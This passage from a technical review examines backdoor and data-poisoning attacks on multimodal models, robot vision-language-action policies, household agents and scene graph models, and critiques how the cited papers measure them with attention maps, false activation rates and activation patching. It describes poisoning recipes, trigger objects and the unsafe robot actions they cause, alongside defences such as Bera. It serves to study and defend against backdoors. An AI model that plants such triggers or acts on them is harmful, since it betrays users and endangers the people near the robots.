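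To test whether the pattern could cause the effect by itself, Li and colleagues trained the pattern-making network against an unpoisoned model (last row of the table). The attack succeeded 3.9% of the time on RefCOCO, so the poisoned training accounts for nearly all of the effect there. On Flickr30k Entities it succeeded 16.7% of the time, about two-fifths of IAG's rate, so the share of the effect that clearly comes from the backdoor is much smaller. A tighter control would be to show a clean model the same images that fooled the poisoned one.

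### Comparing three regions

The share of attention on the trigger is meaningless for this attack because it is always 100%, as it was for Hao and colleagues' full-image patterns. Kou and colleagues had the same problem with a faint icon pattern tiled over the whole screen. Every region their detector returned lay inside the trigger, and they dismissed the resulting 100% hit rate as trivial.

A useful map would compare attention on the user's object, the attacker's object and the background. If the two objects don't overlap, the three shares of image attention add up to 100%. The following figures are invented and assume a picture in which the user's object covers a tenth of the area and the attacker's object covers slightly more.

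| Condition | User's object | Attacker's object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 12% | 48% | 40% |
| Clean model, no trigger | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Clean model, trigger | 46% | 12% | 42% |

The double subtraction from the first section gives the attacker's object a gain of $(48-10)-(12-10)=36$ points. If the second row had instead read 12%, 13% and 75%, the user's object would have lost just as much attention, but the attacker's object would have gained only one point and the background 33. That would suggest a trigger that disrupts the model's attention without directing it to the attacker's object. A caption reporting only that attention moved away from the user's object would fit both cases.

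The main text of *IAG* relies on success rates as evidence, but an appendix includes one set of attention maps for a single photograph. The maps combine attention from all layers of the image encoder in a backdoored InternVL-2.5-8B. The user asks the model to find the man, but the attacker wants it to find a woman in pink. The map is brightest on the man without the trigger, and the bright area on the woman grows when the trigger is added. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack misleads the model by redirecting its attention.

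These maps are weak evidence that the model has learned a backdoor. They come with no measurements and no clean model for comparison, so the trigger pattern might draw the encoder's attention to the woman even without poisoning. The user's request also can't explain why the encoder attends to the man in the untriggered map, because in this kind of model the encoder processes the image before the question is added. It would produce the same map if the user had asked for the woman. The man is presumably just prominent in the photograph.

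This objection does not apply to the triggered map, because the pattern itself contains information about the attacker's object. But in a variant where InternVL received the pattern without the photograph, the attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time on RefCOCO, close to the usual 66.9%. The pattern evidently contains much of the information the model needs to find the location. Extra attention to the woman could therefore be attention to the part of the pattern that lies over her.

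Li and colleagues also tried naming objects that weren't in the picture, and grounding accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points on every data set. They take this as evidence that the attack does more than detect the named object, since there was nothing to detect. General disruption could also lower accuracy, so it would help to know where the models pointed instead.

A better map would come from the language model, where the question and the picture meet. Averaging over all its heads probably wouldn't work. Kang and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B the averaged attention from the last word of the description to the picture is sparse and noisy, while a few heads consistently pick out the object it names. To find these heads, they first kept those that gave the image a large share of their attention. They then marked the cells of each map with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring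 cells into clusters and calculated

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of marked cells in cluster $i$. This spatial entropy differs from the attention entropy used in Believe Your Eyes because it depends on which cells are neighbours. Twenty-five marked cells in one block give 0, while 25 isolated cells give $\ln 25\approx3.2$. The researchers selected the heads that most often had the lowest values over 1,000 examples.

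The attention in three such heads was enough to draw a correct box around the described object in 86.5% of RefCOCO's validation examples, without further training. That is at least as accurate as the written answers of Li and colleagues' clean LLaVA, so for this task the attention in these heads is a reasonable guide to which object the description refers to.

Researchers could examine the same heads in the backdoored LLaVA. If the heads' attention moved to the attacker's object, the backdoor would already have taken effect by those layers. If it stayed on the user's object while the model returned the attacker's, the decisive change would lie in other heads or later layers. Researchers should select the heads again using ordinary pictures in the backdoored model, because fine-tuning may have changed what the heads do. Changing the question while keeping the trigger should leave the bright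 region in place, and changing the attacker's target should move it.

### Objects that vanish without the trigger

An attacker may also want a model to find nothing. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) studied Grounding DINO, which takes a list of category names and draws a box around every matching object. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a trigger patch together with a small set of extra input vectors, called prompts. In the disappearance attack, a patch in the middle of an object of the target class is meant to make the detector miss that object.

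Their attack success rate is the share of triggered objects that the detector fails to find with confidence above 0.5. They also report average precision, which measures how well the detector ranks correct boxes above wrong ones across all confidence levels. The table shows selected results.

| Data set and target | Trained prompts | Attack success | Average precision, no trigger | Average precision, trigger |
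|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, bus | Text | 100% | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Vehicles, bus | Image | 100% | 84.5 | 3.9 |
| Vehicles, bus | Text and image | 100% | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Mushrooms, chanterelle | Text | 100% | 61.7 | 78.9 |
| Aerial drone, car | Text and image | 90% | 39.8 | 35.2 |

All three attacks on buses have a perfect success rate, but with text prompts alone the trigger made no difference to average precision. In the paper's example, that detector misses the bus both in the clean picture and in the one with the trigger. In the mushroom attack, which supposedly succeeded every time, the trigger raised average precision for the target by 17 points.

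The confidence threshold probably explains how these numbers can occur together. If training lowers the detector's confidence in every bus to 0.4, all of them count as vanished, but their boxes can still rank above the wrong ones and keep average precision high. Raj and Arora warn that the success rate alone is not enough for this reason. They count a disappearance attack as successful only if the trigger at least halves average precision and the clean score stays above the original model's. Subtracting the false activation rate, here the share of objects missed without the trigger, from the success rate would show the problem more directly.

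A detector can miss objects because it has become less confident in general, so an attack meant to make it miss them can appear to succeed by accident. When the attacker instead wanted other vehicles labelled as buses, the text-only method scored 8% on the same data set, because a general loss of confidence doesn't make a detector call a motorcycle a bus. An agent that clicks a small, randomly placed patch 94% of the time is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than a detector that overlooks every bus.

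Comparing pictures with and without the trigger still doesn't establish what the patch does. With text prompts alone and a patch a tenth of the bus's width and height, average precision fell only from 81.7 to 81.2. With a patch half the bus's width and height, it fell from 80.7 to 15.9. The larger patch hides a quarter of the box around the bus, and the researchers also optimised its appearance, so a clean detector might miss many of those buses too. Separating these effects from a learned backdoor would require testing a clean detector on the same patches. A heatmap would help little, because the patch lies on the bus and a bright spot there could come from either the patch or the bus.

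## Robot policies that reach for the trigger object

A robot makes a long series of movements where a screen agent makes a single click, so researchers have more behaviour to compare with the attacker's plan. Most of the robots in this section run on vision-language-action models, a type that includes OpenVLA. At each step, the model takes the latest camera image and the user's written instruction and outputs seven numbers. Three set how far the gripper moves, three set how far it turns, and one opens or closes it. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times in one task.

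### Soup or cookies

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called GoBA that uses ordinary objects as triggers. In one experiment, the user tells the robot to pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket. If a box of cookies is also on the table, the robot picks up the box instead and sets it down on the right. The attacker needs no access to the model and only adds training demonstrations that pair the usual instruction with different movements.

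In the main experiments, the trigger was a box with a toxic warning label, and the poison rate was 10%. The researchers attacked two models, π₀ and OpenVLA, in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. They sorted the triggered runs into three levels. At the lowest level, the arm touches nothing. At the middle level, it reaches for the trigger object but fails to pick it up or to put it where the attacker wanted. At the highest level, it does everything the attacker wanted. The table averages the results over the four suites.

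| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, clean model | Ordinary tasks completed, backdoored model | User's task failed, trigger present | Touched nothing | Tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 94.2% | 94.9% | 100% | 0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 79.6% | 98.9% | 2.5% | 37.2% | 58.4% |

The two models' failure rates are almost the same, but π₀ completed the attacker's task far more often than OpenVLA. OpenVLA is also less capable on ordinary tasks, which probably explains part of the gap. The models attempted the attacker's task at similar rates, with OpenVLA reaching for the box in about 96% of triggered runs and π₀ in 100%.

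A false activation rate would be hard to define here, because a robot can't pick up the box when it's absent. But the backdoored π₀ failed only about 5% of ordinary tasks, so false activations can't have spoiled more than that. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often clean models picked up the box, but a clean robot would have little reason to carry an object nobody had mentioned to one particular spot.

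### Which objects make good triggers

Further tests on OpenVLA used new trigger objects, mainly the cookies, in the LIBERO suite where the robot puts groceries in a basket. Success depended heavily on how easily the gripper could hold the trigger. With the cookies, the robot completed the attacker's task in 62.3% of runs and tried but failed in another 32.5%. With a knife, the hardest object to grasp, it succeeded in only 25.6% and tried but failed in 59.0%. The model had evidently learned to reach for the knife too, so the lower success rate mostly reflects the difficulty of the movement.

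Colour also mattered, with plain white packaging raising success from 62.3% to 77.3% and packaging covered in random noise raising it to 73.1%. Size made little difference, at least when the attacker's task didn't involve grasping the cookies. Success was 52.0% with cookies a tenth of their normal height, width and depth, and 49.3% with normal ones. But a model trained on one size generally didn't respond to another, so the backdoor seems to depend on a fairly specific appearance rather than on cookies in general.

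A poison rate of 2%, or about one poisoned demonstration per task, was enough to make the robot complete the attacker's task in 66.5% of triggered runs. At 1%, only half of the tasks had a poisoned demonstration, and Zhou and colleagues could trigger the attacker's behaviour only in those tasks. The model had therefore learned to respond to the object in the situations where it had seen it during training, not to treat the object alone as a signal to switch goals.

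Adding two more boxes of cookies to the table, one of them close to the original, reduced the robot's success rate from 62.3% to 27.2%. The arm often picked up the original box and then stopped moving. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the box left nearby made the model respond as if it hadn't picked anything up yet.

### Attention from the word "soup"

The paper's attention maps show how much the word "soup" in the instruction attends to each part of the camera image. When the cookies are added, attention stays on the soup in a clean OpenVLA but moves to the cookies in the backdoored model. Many such figures lack this comparison with a clean model, but the paper gives only example maps, without measurements.

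Zhou and colleagues also show runs in which the attack failed, which is unusual. In one, the robot drops the cookies and tries again, and attention stays on them throughout. In another, the robot goes for the soup as the user asked. Attention is split between the soup and the cookies at first, but attention to the cookies fades as the gripper approaches the soup. In these examples, the maps match what the robot does.

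However, the maps come from the model's first layer, where the token for "soup" doesn't yet contain information from any other token. The word is the same at every step, so its attention can change during a run only because the camera image changes. The arm's movement towards the soup may therefore cause the fading attention to the cookies, rather than result from it. In LLaVA-1.5, tampering with image attention in the first two layers hardly affected the answers. If OpenVLA is similar, a first-layer map is also a poor guide to what the output depends on.

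The cookies are also both the trigger and the object to grasp. A robot has to locate a box to pick it up, so attention to the cookies could be part of grasping them rather than detecting the trigger. In one variant of the attack, the cookies are only the trigger. When they are present, the robot should pick up the soup as usual but put it in the wrong place, which it did in 49.3% of runs. Grasping couldn't explain attention to the cookies in this variant, but Zhou and colleagues show no maps for it.

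### Failing a task and completing the attacker's

*BadVLA* (2025) describes a robot backdoor with no particular goal beyond making the robot fail when it sees the trigger. The attacker first trains the part of the model that processes images so that triggered images get very different internal features from clean ones. The rest of the model is then trained only on clean images, so it doesn't learn what to do with the altered features. In the paper's examples, the arm starts out normally, drifts off course and misses the object.

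*TMT* (2026) compares three attacks on one task, in which the user asks the robot to put a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in the basket. With BadVLA's white patch in view, the robot moves away from the objects. Under GoBA, it picks up the toxic box and carries it off. Under DropVLA, which makes the gripper open, the robot approaches the right object but can't hold on to it.

All three count as complete successes if the only question is whether the user's task failed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, use this standard for untargeted attacks, with attack success defined as one minus the task success rate. A robot that always fails would get a perfect score. *BadVLA* tested models like this, which ordinary poisoning had damaged so badly that they completed no tasks with or without the trigger. Its own formula avoids the problem:

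$$\text{attack success}=\Big(1-\frac{B_{\text{trigger}}}{C_{\text{trigger}}}\Big)\times\frac{B_{\text{no trigger}}}{C_{\text{no trigger}}}$$

Here $B$ and $C$ are the task success rates of the backdoored and clean models, and the result can't exceed 100%. With a red mug as the trigger, the backdoored model completed 5.0% of tasks in one suite, compared with 95.0% for the clean model. Without the mug, the backdoored model completed 100% and the clean model 98.3%. The formula gives $(1-5.0/95.0)\times(100/98.3)\approx96.4\%$, and the permanently broken models score zero.

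Even with this correction, failure is weaker evidence than the attacker's behaviour, because a robot can fail in countless ways and for many reasons. Bayes' rule makes the difference explicit. An observation shifts the odds that a model has a backdoor by the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{no backdoor})}$$

In another suite, the clean model failed 5.0% of the time with the mug in view and the backdoored one failed every time, so one failure multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 20. But *AttackVLA* also tested patches designed to confuse a model without altering its training, and two of these attacks made an unpoisoned OpenVLA fail every task. For such a patch, the ratio of failure rates is 1, and a failure is no evidence of a backdoor. If a clean robot would move the cookies to the attacker's chosen spot once in 500 runs, which is probably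 an overestimate, and a backdoored one does it 60% of the time, one such run multiplies the odds by 300.

Testing other patches can strengthen the case for an untargeted backdoor. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, showed a BadVLA model two patches that differed from its trigger, each covering a tenth of the image. The model completed all 20 runs with each, so its failures with the trigger weren't a reaction to just any patch.

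*BadVLA* also gives better evidence about the model's internal state than a heatmap would. The cosine similarity between features of clean and triggered images was 0.98 before the attack and 0.21 afterwards. When the researchers removed the part of the training objective that pushes these features apart, average attack success dropped from 98.8% to 1.2%, while the robot still completed 92.1% of ordinary tasks. The separation was therefore necessary for the backdoor, but it isn't the same as a learned action. A heatmap that highlights the trigger couldn't show whether the trigger made the robot perform a particular action or merely disrupted it.

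A backdoor that produces a specific behaviour is harder to plant than one that only makes the robot fail, but it is also more informative. In *AttackVLA*, BadVLA's digital trigger made robots fail at least about 99% of tasks on each of three models, while an attack that had to produce a chosen sequence of movements succeeded 58.4% of the time on average. On OpenVLA, that second attack always worked in one suite but only 19.2% of the time in the suite with the longest tasks. Long tasks are difficult for OpenVLA even without a backdoor, and Zhou and colleagues' clean version completed only 53.7% of them, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean the backdoor is weak.

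### How Bera removes a trigger

The best-known attention account of robot backdoors is *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which maps attention in a vision transformer. Clean and triggered images produce similar maps in the early layers, but in the later layers the trigger draws attention away from the objects the robot needs. The researchers call this "deep-layer attention grabbing" and consider it the main reason the backdoor works. GoBA's first-layer maps are compatible with this finding because they show attention from a word to the picture, so they must come from the language model, which runs after the image encoder.

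Their defence, Bera, runs while the robot is working and doesn't retrain the model. It has four steps.

1. Find unusual image tokens. Bera collects tokens from successful runs without the trigger and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how their values normally vary together. For each new token $b_j$, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu)$$

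and flags the token if $s_j$ exceeds a threshold. With a single value that normally averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 would be three standard deviations away and get a distance of 9.

2. Keep the tokens with high attention. In each layer from the middle to the last, Bera averages the attention that every image token receives, sorts the tokens into six groups and selects the group with the highest attention. A token stays on the list only if it is in the top group in at least one of these layers and is also unusual.

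3. Mask the remaining tokens, which should correspond to the trigger.

4. Rebuild the image. A decoder fills in the masked patches from their surroundings, and the robot acts on the rebuilt picture.

The second step would pick out a top group in any image, with or without a trigger, so the first step has to detect whether a trigger is present. The researchers chose six groups to match the six joints of the robot arm, although the number of joints has no obvious connection to attention to an image.

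The real-robot tests of Bera used a checkerboard trigger that covered 10% of the view and a poison rate of 30%. The attacker's target was a specific unsafe movement, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table, so the attack success rate measures how often the robot made that movement rather than how often it failed its task. The table shows the rates before and after the defence, each from 30 trials.

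| Model and task | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Ordinary task success, before | Ordinary task success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, grasp a can | 96.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| OpenVLA, lift a cube | 93.3% | 3.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA, pull out a tissue | 93.3% | 3.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| OpenVLA, shake hands | 90.0% | 6.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| DexGraspVLA, grasp a can | 96.7% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
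| DexGraspVLA, lift a cube | 90.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| DexGraspVLA, pull out a tissue | 93.3% | 13.3% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| DexGraspVLA, shake hands | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

On DexGraspVLA, the robot also went back to doing what the user wanted in 74.2% of triggered trials, compared with 34.2% for the best competing defence. The defended robot completed about 86% of ordinary tasks, so preventing the unsafe movement was easier than restoring the right one.

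### Does the recovery support the attention account?

Li and colleagues illustrate the late-layer shift but don't report what share of attention falls on the trigger in any layer. They compare clean images with triggered ones but don't compare backdoored models with clean ones, and a checkerboard that fills a tenth of the view might attract late-layer attention in a clean model too. They also argue that the robot does well on ordinary images because the early layers are similar but, as with LLaVA, the absence of the trigger is enough to explain this.

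The recovery is real, but it doesn't depend on the attention account being true. Bera removes the trigger from the picture, and that alone should stop the backdoor. Fu and colleagues showed this directly by painting over the trigger at its known location, without using an attention map. BadVLA models that had failed every triggered run then completed 96.1% of runs.

Li and colleagues also tested Bera on DexGraspVLA with one component removed at a time. The score is the average of the percentage of ordinary tasks completed and the percentage of attacks prevented.

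| Version of Bera | Average score over four tasks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 47.1 |
| Without outlier detection | 57.5 |
| Without the attention filter | 78.8 |
| Without reconstruction (tokens set to zero) | 68.3 |
| Complete | 87.5 |

Removing outlier detection reduced performance by 30 points, while removing the attention filter reduced it by just under nine. The method therefore seems to find the trigger mainly by noticing that its tokens are unusual, with attention helping to exclude false alarms. However, the comparison may understate attention's contribution. The researchers replaced a missing component with a random 10% of the image tokens. If they then masked only the tokens in both this random sample and the high-attention group, they would have masked only about a tenth of the trigger.

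Some of the same researchers took a more cautious view of attention a few months later in *TrustVLA*. They studied BadVLA and another robot backdoor, INFUSE, and found that the trigger doesn't need to dominate the model's attention. Instead, they looked for tokens that rank higher in the late layers than in the model as a whole, using the ratio

$$\frac{\text{average attention received in late layers}}{\text{average attention received in all layers}}$$

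Suppose a trigger token receives 2% of the attention in late layers and 0.5% overall, while a token on the soup can receives 5% in both. The can would be brighter in a late-layer heatmap, but the trigger's ratio of late-layer to overall attention would be 4, compared with 1 for the can. The shift in attention isn't always confined to the last layers. Attention to the trigger peaked in the middle layers for INFUSE and was concentrated in the middle and late layers for BadVLA.

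*TrustVLA* uses this ratio only to suggest regions. It then covers each one, as in the earlier tests on vision transformers, and accepts a region only if covering it returns a separate measure of the model's internal uncertainty to its normal range. In a test on BadVLA, the robot completed 74.0% of triggered runs when regions were chosen by attention alone, and 88.4% with the full method. Fu and colleagues don't compare the 74.0% with a result for randomly chosen regions, but a small random region would seldom cover the trigger. The 74.0% is therefore reasonable evidence that late-layer attention tends to rise at the trigger. It is better evidence than example maps, but it doesn't show whether attention carries the trigger's effect.

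One could test that by blocking attention to the trigger's tokens in the late layers, as Zhang and colleagues did in LLaVA, and checking whether the robot returns to the user's task.

### When the trigger isn't there

A model can also learn the attacker's behaviour without learning exactly when to produce it. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models acting as agents that carry out household tasks in simulated homes. The agents choose actions such as picking up an object, and the simulator computes the movements. The backdoor was meant to make the agent put a knife on the sofa when it saw one in one set of homes, and drop a vase on the floor when it saw one in the other.

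Objects like these are harder to learn than a fixed patch because their appearance changes with angle, distance and light. The researchers first fine-tuned three models on a mix of normal and poisoned examples. They counted a false activation when the agent started to reason about a trigger that never appeared in the run, for instance by reporting a knife.

| Model and trigger | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | False activations, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, BEAT | False activations, BEAT |
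|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, knife | 47.6% | 7.0% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, vase | 40.2% | 22.5% | 59.2% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, knife | 46.5% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, vase | 69.0% | 81.3% | 80.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, knife | 32.4% | 10.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o, vase | 55.8% | 19.5% | not tested | not tested |

After ordinary fine-tuning, InternVL3 dropped the vase in 69.0% of homes that had one, but it also started the attacker's plan in 81.3% of homes without a vase. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the plan, while a false activation only requires the agent to start it. Still, the model had learned the attacker's plan much better than it had learned to recognise the trigger.

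Heatmaps from the false activations might show which other objects the model was confusing with a vase, a problem that heatmaps drawn only for homes with a vase wouldn't reveal.

BEAT fixes the imprecision with a second round of training on pairs of images that show the same moment in the same home, one with the trigger and one without. Training rewards the attacker's action when the trigger is present and the normal action when it is absent. The trigger is therefore the only visual difference the model can use to choose between the two actions. The half-trigger examples worked similarly, teaching models to require both a word and a patch. False activations fell to zero in all four cases, and attack success rose.

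Recognising the trigger and carrying out the plan were partly separate skills. When Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on the paired images without the first round of fine-tuning, its F1 score for starting the attacker's plan at the right moments reached 0.993 out of 1, but it put the knife on the sofa in at most 67.6% of runs. With both rounds, the F1 score fell to 0.923 and attack success rose to 77.9%. In many of the remaining failures in these homes, the agent noticed the knife but couldn't navigate to it or pick it up.

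## Scene graph models: attention shares checked by swapping internal features

A scene graph lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them as three-part statements, such as "person, next to, car". Other programs use these lists to write captions, answer questions or guide robots. In November 2026, Chang and colleagues measured how much attention backdoored and clean scene graph models gave to a trigger. They also replaced the internal features that seemed to carry the trigger's effect, while leaving the trigger in the picture.

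### One context vector for every pair

The two models in the study have a similar design. OvSGTR comes from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding Scene Graph Boundaries*, and RelationFormer from Shit, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Relationformer*. Each uses a transformer to produce one vector per candidate object. An extra token, here called the relation token, gathers context from the whole image. To name the relation between a first object $s$ and a second object $o$, a small network $f$ combines three vectors:

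$$e_{s\to o}=f\big([v_s,\;v_o,\;r]\big)$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_o$ describe the two objects, and $r$ is the relation token's final vector, which all pairs in an image share. OvSGTR keeps 100 detected objects, so the same $r$ contributes to predictions for 9,900 ordered pairs. Shit and colleagues chose a shared token because a separate one for each pair would need far too much computation.

The trigger was a 32-pixel-wide green square near the bottom-left corner of the image. The attacker wanted it to make the model predict "in front of" for every relation whose second object was a car. With the square present, "tree – behind – car" should become "tree – in front of – car", while "man – wearing – shirt" should stay the same. The square is usually some distance from the car and may barely affect the car's own vector, but it can influence every pair through $r$.

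The context vector is the same for every pair, so it can't determine which pairs to change. The model has to combine evidence of the trigger, which might come from $r$, with evidence that the second object is a car, which comes from $v_o$.

### Learning the relation but not the trigger

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned clean models on data that included 530 poisoned photographs, a poison rate of 0.7%. They added the square to these photographs and relabelled the relations to cars, but left the object names and boxes unchanged.

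Plain poisoning didn't produce a backdoor. RelationFormer, for example, predicted the attacker's relation about equally often with and without the square. After the training, it also found only 17.1% of the correct relations to cars in clean pictures, down from 27.7%. The household agents in *BEAT* had a similar problem with false activations after ordinary fine-tuning.

The full attack adds two terms to the training loss. A ranking term pushes the attacker's relation up the model's list of statements, because the success rate counts only the top 100. A contrast term trains the model to score that relation high for cars in triggered pictures, but low for cars in clean pictures and for other pairs in triggered ones. The table shows the effect of each step. The open-vocabulary version of OvSGTR trains on 35 of the 50 relations and has to recognise the other 15 from their names, while the closed-set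 version trains on all 50. Net success is the attack success rate minus the false activation rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Attack success | False activation | Net success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, open-vocabulary | Plain poisoning | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 |
| OvSGTR, open-vocabulary | With ranking term | 53.6% | 14.5% | 39.1 |
| OvSGTR, open-vocabulary | Full attack | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0 |
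| OvSGTR, closed-set | Plain poisoning | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0 |
| OvSGTR, closed-set | With ranking term | 21.2% | 20.8% | 0.4 |
| OvSGTR, closed-set | Full attack | 43.3% | 0% | 43.3 |
| RelationFormer | Plain poisoning | 21.4% | 21.2% | 0.2 |
| RelationFormer | With ranking term | 29.7% | 29.5% | 0.2 |
| RelationFormer | Full attack | 48.5% | 4.7% | 43.8 |

In the two closed-set models, the ranking term made the attacker's relation more common both with and without the trigger. Only the contrast term trained these models to distinguish inputs with the trigger from inputs without it.

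The 48.5% success rate probably understates how well the model learned the backdoor, because the scoring is strict. Shit and colleagues explain in their supplement that a statement counts only if both boxes overlap the real objects by at least 50% and both object names and the relation are right. Even the clean RelationFormer found only 27.7% of the correct relations to cars. The backdoored model produced the attacker's relation more reliably than a clean model produces the right one, and it probably failed in many cases because it missed or misnamed an object.

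### Attention to the green square

Chang and colleagues measured the share of the relation token's attention that fell inside the trigger region, averaged over 1,000 images.

| Model and layer | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| OvSGTR, last layer | 0.17% | 7.7% |
| RelationFormer, second-to-last layer | 0.44% | 15.3% |
| RelationFormer, last layer | 0.63% | 0.57% |

The attention share rose 45-fold in OvSGTR. In RelationFormer, it rose about 35-fold in the second-to-last layer but fell slightly in the last layer. Researchers often plot the last layer's attention map for this kind of model, and anyone who looked only at that map would have missed a working backdoor.

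The relation token may not need to attend to the square in the last layer. Each transformer layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so information added in the fifth of the six layers is still there in the sixth. A last-layer map shows only what the token attends to in that layer.

Shit and colleagues used 800-by-800-pixel images, in which a square 32 pixels wide covers 0.16% of the area. The clean RelationFormer's attention shares are about three and four times this baseline, so a modest excess over it would mean little. But the 15.3% share is nearly 100 times the baseline and far above the clean model's share, so a conspicuous patch or an ordinary attention sink can't explain it.

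RelationFormer's attention also differs from the kind described at the start, which compares a token with every part of the image. RelationFormer uses the relation token's own vector to select a few points in the image, then weights the features at those points only. Training could therefore have made the token select the bottom-left corner of every picture, as in the hypothetical case of the learned position. Chang and colleagues compare backdoored models with clean ones, but they don't report the backdoored models' attention shares on pictures without the trigger, which would show whether this happened.

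Another of their experiments shows that the trigger doesn't need a fixed position, at least in OvSGTR. When they put the square in a randomly chosen corner of each picture, net success was still 54.8 points. It was 50.4 points with a black square and 54.3 with a faint text watermark. Green squares 16, 32 and 64 pixels wide all gave 59.0, although the largest covers 16 times the area of the smallest. The researchers don't report attention shares for these models, so we can't tell whether the share follows the size of the trigger or the strength of the backdoor.

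The averages also don't show how attention varied between pictures. A mean of 15.3% could come from about that much attention in every picture, or from nearly all the attention in a sixth of them and almost none in the rest. Separate averages for successful and failed attacks would show whether the model attended more to the square when the backdoor worked.

### The missing measurement

The RelationFormer trained with data poisoning alone would have been a good test of heatmaps. It has the same design as the backdoored model and was trained on the same green squares with the same altered labels, but it had no backdoor. The comparison would be imperfect because the full attack also changes the training loss, but it would avoid the design differences that complicated the AlexNet results.

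Chang and colleagues give no attention share for this model, and their example maps come from the open-vocabulary OvSGTR. They say the backdoored models attended much more to the trigger than the clean one did, especially after the full attack. This implies that at least one of the weaker versions also attended to the trigger, but they don't give its share.

If that version had the ranking term, the result is unremarkable, because its net success was 39.1 points. The result matters more if it was the plainly poisoned version, which gave the attacker's relation 0.4% of the time both with and without the trigger. Extra attention to the square would then have appeared in a model with no working backdoor. The model with the strongest backdoor does have the brightest map, but without numbers for the others, we can't tell how closely brightness is related to backdoor strength.

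### Swapping the context vector

To test whether the context vector mattered, Chang and colleagues ran each backdoored model on two copies of a picture, one with the green square and one without. They kept the object vectors from the triggered run but replaced its context vector with the one from the clean run:

$$e'_{s\to o}=f\big([v_s^{\text{trigger}},\;v_o^{\text{trigger}},\;r^{\text{clean}}]\big)$$

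Net success fell from 59.0 to 0 in the open-vocabulary OvSGTR, from 43.3 to 0 in the closed-set version, and from 43.8 to 1.0 in RelationFormer. RelationFormer still gave the attacker's relation in about 5.7% of triggered cases, but also in 4.7% of clean ones.

The result didn't depend on the choice of relation. "In front of" can plausibly describe a car, so the researchers also trained models to produce "lying on". The swap cut net success from 58.4 to 0 in the open-vocabulary OvSGTR and from 46.9 to 0.2 in RelationFormer.

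The green square stayed in the picture during this swap, so the object vectors could still respond to it. The swap can therefore show which part of the model used the trigger, which covering the square can't do.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the general technique and its pitfalls. A swap finds only features that differ between the two runs. Here the runs differ only in the green square, so the swap tests how the model uses the trigger. The attack also needs the part of the model that recognises cars, but swapping its features would do little because the car is in both pictures.

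They also stress that the direction of the swap matters. Putting clean features into a triggered run tests whether the triggered features were necessary for the attack, while putting triggered features into a clean run tests whether they are sufficient. The next table applies both tests to the scene graph models, depending on where the square has its effect.

| Vectors through which the square acts | Clean context in a triggered run | Triggered context in a clean run |
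|---|---|---|
| Context vector only | Attack stops | Attack appears |
| Context or object vectors, either is enough | Attack continues | Attack appears |
| Context and object vectors, both needed | Attack stops | No attack |
| Object vectors only | Attack continues | No attack |

Chang and colleagues report only the first kind of swap. Because the attack stopped, the square's effect on the object vectors can't have been enough by itself, but it may still have been necessary. Putting the triggered context vector into a clean run would show whether that vector can produce "in front of" for a car whose own vector was never exposed to the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their vision transformers.

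Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that backup components can make an important component look less important than it is. A backup does little until someone disables the main component, and then partly replaces it. Net success is at or near zero after the swap, so these models show no sign of an effective backup.

The swap doesn't test the attention weights. Information about the square may have reached the relation token through direct attention to the square, through attention to other parts of the image where earlier layers had spread the information, or through the object tokens. Replacing $r$ removes the trigger's influence whichever way it arrived. In OvSGTR, 92.3% of the relation token's attention in the last layer went to places other than the square. A direct test would block only the token's attention to the square, much as Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to high-weight image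 tokens in LLaVA, and check whether the attack still worked.

### Could the swap have simply broken the model?

A model given an impossible combination of features might fail for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all three put models into states outside their normal range. They also showed with simple geometry why this can happen even when both sets of features are normal.

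The scene graph swap takes the object vectors from one run and the context vector from another, and such a mixture can fall outside the model's natural states even when both runs are natural. Suppose that a model's state is a pair of numbers, and that all its natural states lie within a distance of 1 from $(0,0)$. Both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are natural, but taking the first number from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ from the centre and therefore outside the range.

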